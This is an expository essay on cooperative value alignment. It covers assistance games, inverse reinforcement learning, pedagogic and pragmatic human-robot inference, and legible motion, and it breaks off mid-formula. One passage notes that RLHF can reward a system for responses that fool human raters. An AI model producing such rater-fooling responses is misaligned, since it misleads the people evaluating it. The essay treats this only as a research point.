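# Legibility and Pedagogy in Cooperative Value Alignment

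## The alignment game and what each player assumes about the other

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. Most formal work on the problem treats an objective as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, but people are poor at writing such rules. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook. A designer who wants a clean floor rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

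One response is to leave the objective open and let the system learn it from a person's behaviour. But the system can learn from behaviour only if it assumes something about why the person behaved that way. A person may keep to the path beside a lawn because the grass is off limits, because both routes suit her equally well, or because she knows a robot is watching and wants to teach it to keep off the grass. What the robot learns depends on which of these it assumes. She has a similar problem when she watches the robot to work out what it has learned.

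### The assistance game

An assistance game is a game between a human and an AI that share one payoff, where only the human knows at the start what that payoff rewards. Fern and co-workers described a version in 2014 as a "hidden-goal MDP" (a Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of decisions in sequence). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the game its general form two years later as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and "assistance game" is now the usual name. Its parts are:

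- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human (H) and to the AI (R, for robot).
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that state s′ comes next when the two players act in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible values of a hidden parameter θ, together with a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that scores every state and pair of actions once θ has a value.
- P₀(s, θ), the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.
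- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Chance first draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior and observe the state and each other's actions throughout the game. At every step both receive the same reward, and both try to maximize its expected discounted sum, E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]. The AI's strategy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it cannot infer θ from the rewards. In the 2016 version, the players act at the same time. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human moves first, so the AI can respond to her action.

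The parameter θ can stand for almost anything a person might want. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft, the block-building video game, for *AssistanceZero*. In their game, θ is the plan of a house, and each correct block earns a point while each wrong one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than twenty goals. A simulated player finished about 80% of the house in 158 building actions with the trained assistant, compared with 71% in 200 actions alone.

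The human and the AI share a payoff, so both do better when the AI understands the human. This gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, and neither motive has to be written in separately. Fern's version gave the human no reason to teach because it treated her as part of the environment.

The arrangement also differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training AI assistants. RLHF rewards a system for responses that human raters prefer, so a response that fools the raters earns the same reward as a good one. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on θ itself, so the AI gains nothing by fooling the human, as Laidlaw and colleagues argue. This holds within the model, but the AI's designers must still supply an account of how humans act, and the AI's estimate of θ is only as good as that account.

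### Reading an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. IRL does not specify what the learner should do with the reward function it infers. A robot that watches a person in the morning will learn that she wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the robot should not want coffee for itself. The assistance game settles this by fixing the AI's aim in advance as maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

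To infer θ from an action, the AI needs to know how probable that action would be under each possible θ. A person who always took the best action would make this easy, but people slip. The usual assumption is therefore noisy rationality (also "Boltzmann rationality"), under which a person is exponentially more likely to choose an action the better it is:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

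Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s for someone whose objective is θ: the reward she gets now plus the reward she can expect afterwards. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. In the limit as β grows, she always takes a best action, choosing evenly among any that tie. If she has only two actions and one is worth one point more than the other, she takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

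The AI holds a belief b, which assigns a probability to each θ. After it sees an action it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

The AI multiplies the old probability of each objective by the probability that a person with that objective would have acted as the human did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts probability toward the objectives that made the human's action more likely.

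*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects several justifications for the noisy-rationality formula. One is that, of all the distributions that match certain features of the observed behaviour, it assumes the least about the rest. Another is that it describes a decision-maker who must spend energy to find out which option is best. Neither establishes that people choose this way, and the paper also describes rival models, common in marketing research, in which a person maximises a utility with random noise added. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do when the researcher already knows the reward, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone. The formula treats errors as independent, but someone with a bad habit makes the same error every time, so an AI that relies on the formula will mistake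 the habit for a preference.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the formula to many kinds of human feedback by treating each as a choice from a set of options, which may be too large to list. What a choice reveals then depends on the options the person rejected as well as the one she took. If she keeps to a path, for example, that is evidence of how she feels about walking on the grass only if she could have crossed it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the basic game's assumption that the human knows θ perfectly from the first move. Instead, she acts noisily on an estimate of her own reward, which approaches the truth only over time.

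### Three things to infer, and beliefs about beliefs

Each player watches the other, and it is easy to run together the things they might be trying to find out. There are three.

The AI tries to infer the human's objective, θ. This is the inference that IRL performs.

The human may try to infer the AI's objective. Research on legible motion, meaning motion that lets an onlooker quickly tell the goal, began with cases such as a robot arm reaching across a table for a target that the person opposite does not know. In the basic assistance game, the human does not need to infer the AI's objective, because she knows that the AI's payoff is the same as hers.

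Even in the basic game, the human may also try to infer what the AI currently believes about her objective, because the belief b governs what the AI will do next and therefore what she still needs to teach it. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which their assistant builds the walls of a house too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant responds by removing the others. The tall walls showed her what height the assistant believed she wanted. Someone unsure whether the assistant was working for her at all could not have told from the walls whether it had a mistaken belief or a different objective. The basic game rules out this doubt by assuming that the human knows the AI is working for her.

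When each player reasons about the other's beliefs, the reasoning has no obvious stopping point. The AI has a belief about θ. To predict the AI, the human needs a belief about that belief, and to interpret her actions, the AI needs a belief about her belief about its belief. In *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Manea describes an infinite sequence of first-order, second-order, third-order and higher beliefs. In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to represent the whole sequence. He gave each player a "type", which specifies what the player believes about the unknown facts and the other players' types. All the higher-level beliefs follow from the types. The players have a common prior if they all form their beliefs by updating the same probability distribution on their private information.

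The higher levels can change what people do. Manea gives an example in which two players each gain 2/5 if conditions are good and both take a risky action, while a player who takes it alone loses 3/5. One player learns the conditions and, if they are good, sends an email. The two computers then exchange confirmations until a message is lost. Each message has a one-half probability of being lost. After many confirmations, both players know that conditions are good, know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. Even then, the only rational choice is the safe action, which earns nothing. Cutting the chain off at a convenient depth is therefore an assumption that needs to be justified.

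Two conditions together remove the problem in the assistance game. The first is a common prior. The AI starts with this prior as its belief, and the human knows the prior, so she knows the AI's initial belief. The second is prior coordination, which means that the players agree on their strategies before the human learns θ. The AI then knows how probable each of her actions is under each θ, and she knows that it will update on exactly those probabilities. She can therefore calculate the AI's new belief after every move as well as it can, so the only private information in the game is her knowledge of θ.

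Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a single coordinator who sees everything the two players see in common and gives each of them a rule for acting. They prove that, for any assistance game, the coordinator faces a one-player decision problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each pairing of a world state with an objective. At least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the AI's belief. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general problem of coordinating two players with separate information, though it is still hard. They acknowledge that a real person does not follow a strategy given to her by a coordinator, and they call the assumption that one could program both players "clearly infeasible in reality".

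*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who start with no shared language and must learn to coordinate over T rounds. The human's preference can change between rounds, and the AI sees each round's score, which it cannot do in the basic game. Each human action must both produce reward and act as a signal to the AI. The paper compares the players' total reward with a benchmark of about 63% of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have achieved, because exceeding that fraction is computationally intractable. Without prior agreement, the shortfall is guaranteed to grow no faster than roughly T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared code that maps sequences of human actions to AI strategies, the guarantee improves to roughly T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants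 and logarithmic factors. Only the smaller rate is proven to be the best any algorithm can achieve, so part of the gap may be due to the algorithms rather than the lack of a shared code.

Other researchers stop the regress by assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and train the AI to respond to it as well as possible, so the reasoning ends with the AI. Lazarski and Fisac use four levels: a human who acts as if alone, an AI that assumes such a human, a human who anticipates that AI, and an AI that interprets her accordingly. They prove that further levels add no benefit in one class of games. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) instead look for an equilibrium between a human who teaches and an AI that expects teaching. They acknowledge that the human cannot observe the AI's belief directly, but assume that she can work it out or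 infer it from the AI's behaviour, and they treat her mistakes as part of the noise in her choices.

### The expert as a poor teacher

Standard IRL assumes the human on the lowest rung of the ladder, who acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a human can be a worse teacher than one who adapts to her pupil. Their proof uses a small apprenticeship game in which the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The AI starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The AI watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

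Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Acting as an expert, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The AI assumes expert behaviour, concludes that θ is below one half, plans for the average of that range, 1/4, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the AI still assumes she is an expert, concludes that θ is exactly one half, and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains about four overall. (These payoffs are worked out from the paper's reward function.) By the paper's calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly one half.

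The AI in this story wrongly concludes from her action that θ is one half, and she benefits from the mistake. She knows what the AI will conclude from each action, so she picks the one whose conclusion serves her best. Her gain depends on having the right observer model, which is her assumption about how the AI draws inferences from what it sees.

An experiment in the same paper makes the same point with a larger problem. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid where some areas are worth more than others. The robot learns from the demonstration using a standard IRL algorithm, then must act alone from a random starting place. The expert demonstrator heads for the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The adaptive demonstrator visits both valuable areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better after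 adaptive demonstrations and had less regret, which is the reward it loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward.

The robot's assumption about her reliability, a parameter that plays the same role as β, also affected regret, which was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different objectives lead to the same path, so her demonstration cannot show the robot which one is hers.

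Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the adaptive one had access to the robot's inference procedure. The experiment therefore shows what a well-informed teacher would gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way, but the experiment had no human participants and so did not test that prediction.

### The grass and the pavement

If people sometimes teach and sometimes simply act, an AI has to decide how to interpret their actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this choice with a robot that needs to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The robot starts with the information that the pavement is always allowed, and it watches a human walk to her destination.

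A literal human acts only to achieve her objective. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement, and if the grass is fine, she is equally likely to take either. A pedagogic human acts partly to teach the AI her objective. If the grass is fine, she always walks on it to show that it is, so she takes the pavement only when the grass is off limits. A literal AI assumes that the human is literal, while a pragmatic AI assumes that she is pedagogic (Milli and Dragan call this AI "pedagogic" as well).

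Now the human takes the pavement. Milli and Dragan give no figures for the beliefs that result, but Bayes' rule supplies them once one assumes a prior, and one half is the natural choice. For the literal AI, the pavement has probability 1/2 if the grass is fine and 1 if it is off limits. The probability that the grass is fine becomes (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2), which is 1/3. For the pragmatic AI, the pavement has probability 0 if the grass is fine, so the answer is 0. Each AI is right about the human it assumes and wrong about the other:

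| Belief that the grass is fine, after seeing her take the pavement (assumed prior 1/2) | She is in fact literal | She is in fact pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| Literal AI | 1/3, correct | 1/3, too weak an inference |
| Pragmatic AI | 0, too strong an inference | 0, correct |

The two wrong entries are cases of misspecification, a mismatch between a player's model of the other and how the other really behaves. The pragmatic AI with a literal human treats a choice she made by coin toss as a message. On these numbers, it becomes certain of something false in a quarter of all cases, when the grass is fine but she happens to take the pavement. This certainty is also hard to undo, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is still zero. A finite β makes the AI less certain, because it then allows some chance that a pedagogic human slipped. The literal AI with a pedagogic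 human makes the opposite mistake. It still gives the grass a one in three chance of being fine after she has told it as clearly as she can to keep off.

The figure of 1/3 depends on how one counts her options as well as on the prior. Suppose the lawn offers three equally good routes and the pavement one, and a literal human picks among all four at random when the grass is fine. The probability that she takes the pavement if the grass is fine is then 1/4, and the literal AI's belief that the grass is fine falls to 1/5. Lazarski and Fisac treat equivalent actions as a single action for this reason. The pragmatic AI's belief stays at zero however many routes cross the lawn.

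Whether either error does harm depends on what the AI does next. Both AIs think the grass is probably off limits, so they would give the same answer if they only had to name the likelier possibility. But suppose, as an invented example, that crossing the lawn gains 3 points if the grass is fine and loses 1 if it is not, while staying off earns nothing. The literal AI believes there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is fine, which makes crossing worth 1/3 of a point on average, so it crosses. The pragmatic AI puts that chance at 0 and stays off. Averaged over the two possibilities for the grass, a literal AI with a pedagogic human earns 1 point, a pragmatic AI with a literal human earns 0.75, and a pragmatic AI with a pedagogic human earns 1.5. Milli and Dragan prove that, under assumptions about how each player responds to the other, a pragmatic AI with a literal human never does better than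 a literal AI with a pedagogic human in any game with a shared payoff.

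## The case for treating human actions as deliberate teaching

In the lawn example, the highest-scoring pair was a human who teaches and an AI that expects teaching. Researchers who want to build such an AI start from the claim that someone who wants her helper to do well will choose actions that show it what she wants. Fisac and colleagues argue that people already do this with each other and will "naturally project mental states" onto robots too. An AI that expects this habit can learn more from each action and start helping sooner than one that ignores it.

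Experiments are needed to establish whether people teach in this way. Most of the published work consists of calculations of how much an AI gains by expecting them to.

### Teacher and learner as a fixed point

The underlying model comes from a psychology paper, *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), in which a teacher knows a concept and picks examples to convey it. The teacher favours examples that rule out likely mistakes, so a learner who knows that a teacher picked them can conclude more from them. Most earlier models of learning had assumed that examples arrive more or less at random.

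Write h for a hypothesis about the concept and d for the examples. The model has two equations, where ∝ means "proportional to":

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

In the upper equation, the teacher prefers examples that leave the learner with a strong belief in the truth. The exponent α sets the strength of this preference. At α = 0 she picks at random among the examples that fit, and as α grows she comes to use only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, partly because a less selective teacher copes better when she has misjudged what the learner thinks. The lower equation is Bayes' rule, where the probability of each example comes from how the teacher chooses examples.

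Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with someone who is not teaching, work out what a learner would conclude from her behaviour, work out how a teacher would act knowing how that learner draws conclusions, and repeat until nothing changes, which gives a fixed point.

The lawn shows how this goes. The literal AI, having seen her take the pavement, gave the grass a 1/3 chance of being fine. A teacher who anticipates this learner sees that the pavement misleads, and when the grass is fine she takes it only a quarter of the time. A learner who expects that teacher lowers the chance to 1/5. Further rounds give 1/7, then 1/9, and so on towards zero, which is the pragmatic AI's answer. (These figures come from applying the two equations, with α = 1 and a prior of one half, to the lawn.)

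Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices match the result these rounds would reach, not that people work through the rounds in their heads. They also point out that the equations can have several solutions, and that the choice of starting behaviour determines which one results.

Seventy-three undergraduates played a guessing game that tested the model. Eighteen began as teachers. Each saw a rectangle on a board and clicked on points to help a learner locate it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in the corners and outside points just beyond the edge. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest the edge. Learners who heard that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while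 learners who had picked the points themselves did not. Contrary to the model, when one point was inside and the other outside, learners who had not first played the teacher tended not to put the inside point in a corner.

In a second experiment, 84 people were shown three lines of different lengths as examples of a "widget" and rated whether other lines were widgets. Some were told that a teacher had chosen the three lines, and others that the lines were a random sample. The people who were told about a teacher accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not a teacher had really chosen the lines, so the difference came from what they assumed about how the lines were chosen.

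People can evidently teach by example and interpret examples as teaching. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) reports something similar for a harder subject, regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings. It found that helpful teachers gave examples in clusters, which a learning algorithm could use. But the participants in the rectangle game were told to teach and had no partner or other job, whereas an AI assistant will mostly see people who are busy with something else.

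### From lessons to shared tasks

Fisac and colleagues brought the fixed point into the assistance game with one important change to the teacher's goal. The teacher in the psychological model wants the learner to believe the truth, whereas the human in an assistance game wants to get a task done, such as cooking dinner. She cares what the robot believes only because a better-informed robot is more helpful, so she teaches when doing so helps her make dinner and otherwise just cooks.

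The whole solution rests on a function Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ). This is the best the team can expect when the world is in state s, the robot holds belief b, the human does a_H, the robot does a_R and the true objective is θ. The Q in the basic noisy-rationality formula had no b in it. Adding b means that the value of the human's action now includes what it does to the robot's belief. In each turn the robot moves first and the human sees its move before she chooses her own. The solution then has four parts:

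1. The human chooses noisily by joint value: P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).
2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using that formula as the probability of what she did: b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ).
3. The robot picks the action a_R with the highest expected value, Σ Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) · P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ), where the sum runs over every objective and every action she might take in reply.
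4. The value of the present turn is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next: Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)].

The fourth line is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning over several steps. In ordinary planning, the planner knows in advance how each action will change the situation. Here the situation includes the robot's belief, and how that belief changes depends on the human's choice formula. That formula depends on Q, which the equation is supposed to find. Fisac and colleagues handle this circularity by working backwards from the last turn. At each turn they look for values of Q and a way of reading the human's actions that are consistent with each other. More than one such pair may exist, and they leave open how to choose between them.

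The test used ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The team scores only if it makes the meal the human wants, and she cannot tell the robot which meal that is. In one example, she wants soup, which has no spinach, while the robot initially expects salad, which does. She waits on the second turn. A literal robot infers too little from this, and the team fails. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both runs, so the difference in outcome comes only from how the robot interprets them.

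They then ran the game with simulated humans, four recipes, and a robot that started with no information about which recipe the human wanted. The table gives the share of games in which the team cooked the right meal.

| Simulated human | Expert human with literal robot | Pedagogic human with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

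At β = 5 the pragmatic robot and its teacher succeed more than twice as often. At β = 1 neither pair succeeds much more than one time in four, partly because of the scoring. A meal is worth 1 or 0, so no two actions can differ in value by more than 1. At β = 1 the human is therefore at most 2.7 times as likely to take the best action as the worst, compared with up to 148 times at β = 5. With β at 1, she spoils many of the meals herself, and the robot can learn little from her actions.

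The 97% was measured with a simulated human who follows exactly the formula that the pragmatic robot uses to interpret her, so the robot's model of her is correct by construction. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it does not separate the gain due to her teaching from the gain due to the robot's expecting it.

### Making the calculation affordable

The early methods struggled with even four recipes. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formulation, an imaginary coordinator chooses, at each step, an action for the robot and a rule specifying what the human should do under every possible objective. With |A_H| human actions and |Θ| objectives, there are |A_H|^|Θ| such rules. Each player has four actions, one for each of three ingredients and one for doing nothing. If there are six recipes as possible objectives, the human has 4,096 possible rules. Pairing each rule with each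 robot action gives the planner 16,384 combinations to consider at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw that the planner can skip nearly all of them. The human knows her objective. Once the planner has a particular robot plan in view, including how the robot would answer each of her actions, it can work out her best action under each objective directly. Write σ for a robot plan that begins with a_R, and σ′ for the way that plan continues after she does a_H. The value of the plan is then:

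V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V(σ′, s′, θ)

The planner now searches over the robot's four actions instead of 16,384 combinations, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the best plan. In a kitchen with two ingredients, the old exact method took about 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took a tenth of a second with three recipes and a third of a second with six.

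The update is "generalized" because the human no longer has to act perfectly. The planner can replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works with any model of her choices that depends only on the values of her actions, such as noisy rationality.

Large problems remained hard even with less computation spent on the human's decision rules, because planning with hidden information is hard in general. Laidlaw and colleagues later found that PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, could easily build a Minecraft house from a known plan but struggled to help when it had to discover the plan.

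The faster method made it possible to examine how optimal players behave. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here adding an ingredient is more likely to confuse the robot than waiting is. The robot infers from the pause that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup.

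Malik and colleagues also varied the simulated human and the robot's model of her separately. When she taught, the team made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she chose her actions noisily. When she did not teach, the team succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was not. A good part of the benefit in these kitchens therefore depends on the human, so a designer cannot supply it by programming the robot.

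Malik and colleagues ran a pilot to test whether real people would teach a robot. Twelve participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told them that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would only watch. Over all the games, the pragmatic student did only slightly better than the literal observer, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The student had a clear advantage only in games with five recipes, and each robot played twelve of those in total. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the student.

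Many participants said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots. One described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", so she was teaching even when the robot was not designed to interpret her actions as teaching. However, the participants knew that the robot had to learn their recipe from two turns of cooking, which is a strong hint to teach. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

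### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

The results so far are averages over many games, but Lazarski and Fisac prove that in some situations a literal robot cannot learn the right objective, no matter how well the human acts. They give each of their four levels of reasoning a short name.

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were alone, with reliability β_H.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the human is H0, updates its belief accordingly and responds with some noise of its own, set by β_R.
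- H2 is a human who works out what R1 would conclude from each of her actions and what it would then do, and values the action by the result for the team.
- R3 is a robot that assumes the human is H2, updates its belief accordingly and takes the best response.

R3 is the robot that a designer would actually build. The other three exist only inside its calculations.

In one example, a human and a robot play a building game. One block already stands on another, and two blocks remain. The human places one, then the robot places the other. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while Goal B needs one at the side and one on top. The team gains a point for each correctly placed block and loses one for each misplaced block.

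| Human's block | Robot's block | Payoff if she wants A | Payoff if she wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the human places her block at the side. A flawless H0 always does this if she wants A. If she wants B, both places are equally good, so she chooses the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior belief that she wants A. By Bayes' rule, R1's belief in A becomes b / (b + ½(1 − b)), which simplifies to 2b/(1 + b).

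That is the most R1 can learn, and a less reliable human would leave it even less sure. In *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) calls this limit a hard bound on what the robot can infer, however rational the human is. For example, if the robot starts at b = 0.2, a side placement raises its belief in A to only 1/3.

After the human places her block at the side, R1's belief in A goes from b to 2b/(1 + b). R1 will put its own block at the side only if this new belief is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3. If b is below 1/3, a human who wants A cannot get it with either move. If she places her block at the side, R1 still thinks B more likely and puts its block on top, which completes B. If she places hers on top, R1 becomes certain of B and puts its block at the side, which also completes B.

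Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term because she cannot change its course. The word is fair for the game as they set it up, but they leave out some moves, such as putting her block down at the far end of the table. They exclude this move because it is very unlikely under either goal, and they add that a robot that saw it would typically lose confidence and do nothing. So a real person might find a way to stop the robot, though not to steer it to A.

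The same thing happens in games with any number of goals whenever the best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal that the robot thinks possible. If two goals have exactly the same best actions, R1 learns nothing about which of them she has.

### How the pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling

R3 escapes because H2 does not regard the two placements as equally good ways to reach B. A numerical case shows why. (The figures are worked out from the paper's formulas, with b = 0.2 and β_R = 1.)

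After a top placement, R1 is certain that the human wants B and makes the right move for B 88% of the time, failing otherwise because of its own noise. After a side placement, R1 assigns A a probability of 1/3, so it still favours B but makes the right move for B only 66% of the time. A human who wants B therefore chooses top, which earns her 1.76 points on average, compared with 1.32 for side. One who wants A chooses side, which earns her 0.68, compared with −0.24 for top.

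Each placement now corresponds to only one goal. When R3 sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that the goal is A, because a perfectly rational H2 who wanted B would have put the block on top. R3 then places its own block at the side. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, this happens for any starting belief between 0 and 1.

Lazarski and Fisac say that an action has "pedagogic leverage" towards a goal when H2 would choose it for that goal and for no other. One round of this reasoning is enough if every goal has at least one such action and the team can signal the goal while still earning as much as if the robot had known it all along. The block game meets both conditions. Side followed by side earns the full 2 points for A, and top followed by side earns the full 2 points for B.

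H2 and R3 are then an optimal pair because the team earns what a fully informed team would earn, and no strategy can beat that. Since the payoff is shared, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the reasoning can stop at R3.

Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks the conditions and finds the signals at the same time:

1. Work out how a perfectly rational H0 would act under each goal.
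2. For each human action, compute R1's belief, its noisy response and the resulting value to H2.
3. For each goal, collect H2's best actions.
4. Stop and report failure if any action turns up under two goals, or if any of them would cost the team value even with the best robot response.
5. Otherwise return the list of actions for each goal.

The robot then only has to look up which goal the human's action belongs to and help with that goal. The running time is proportional to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|, about the same as planning for a goal the robot already knows. For games that pass the check, this removes the computational obstacle that Malik and colleagues could only reduce.

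### What the guarantee requires

Many games will not meet these conditions. In the paperclip game, the human with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 points on her own turn to send a useful signal, and even that small loss puts the game outside the class. The conditions also require at least as many human actions as goals, because no two goals may share an action. A player in the Minecraft game cannot single out one of more than 10^400 house plans by placing one block. Lazarski and Fisac call the case in which one action serves several goals "split leverage" and leave it, along with a multi-step version of the algorithm, to later work.

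The demand on the human's rationality is more troubling. R3 becomes certain only as β_H approaches infinity. In the block game with b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, R3's belief in A after a side placement is only 31% at β_H = 1, so it still builds the wrong structure. Its belief rises to 71% at β_H = 5 and 95% at β_H = 10.

When the robot holds a wrong belief more firmly, the human must choose the better action more reliably to correct it. Suppose the robot now starts out 99% sure of B. R1 will remain nearly sure of B after either placement, so by the same formulas, a human who wants B gains only 0.017 points by choosing top. R3's belief in A after a side placement passes one half only when β_H reaches about 270, because at lower values the robot can't count on her to act on such a small difference. ChefWorld's most reliable noisy human had a β of 5, though on a different scale of payoffs.

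The advantage also depends on R1 occasionally taking an action other than its best one. If R1 always took its best action, the two placements would again be equally good for a human who wants B, for any starting belief below 1/3, and the signal would disappear. Lazarski and Fisac show that as R1 becomes more decisive, β_H has to grow exponentially to preserve the advantage.

Psychologists have documented systematic departures from rational choice since the 1970s, as Ho and Griffiths (2021) note in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. Engineers still assume rationality because they can apply that assumption to any new situation, whereas a list of known biases gives them little guidance outside the cases where psychologists observed those biases.

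Lazarski and Fisac have a reply that does not depend on the model being accurate. R3 responds to what the human does, whatever she has in mind, and each structure has a placement that will produce it. A person who noticed that a side placement gets her A could use that knowledge without reasoning about R1. With R1, she cannot choose the structure through her placement. This argument about control does not need the strong assumptions above, but a human who wants B and has not learned the code will place her block at the side half the time and get A.

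How quickly people would learn such a code is an empirical question. Lazarski and Fisac checked their theory without human participants, by computing the robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of starting beliefs and values of β_H and β_R.

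## The case for AI behaviour that shows its objective

A pragmatic robot relies on the human knowing what it currently believes. If she gets this wrong, she may teach the robot something it already knows and leave its real mistake uncorrected.

Some roboticists therefore want the robot to help by acting so that a person can tell what it is pursuing or what it believes she wants. If she can tell early, she can stop a wrong action while it is still easy to stop, and leave the robot alone when it is right. The basic assistance game gives the robot no reason to act this way, because the human in that game can calculate the robot's belief after every move, while a real person has to judge it from what she sees.

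### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the right goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the distinction to handwriting. People write their diaries in their everyday hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the result.

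Both measures start from a cost function C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to minimise, such as the length of its hand's path. A motion's predictability score falls exponentially with its cost, as exp(−C), so the most predictable motion is the lowest-cost one that reaches the goal.

Legibility also needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Dragan and colleagues assume that she uses Bayes' rule and treats cheaper paths as exponentially more likely, which is noisy rationality applied to the robot. Let S be the starting point, Q the point the robot has reached, and V_G(X) the lowest cost of getting from X to goal G. Then:

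P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The fraction compares the best journey to G that includes the path so far with the best journey to G from the start. A goal loses probability when the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion, which lasts for a time T:

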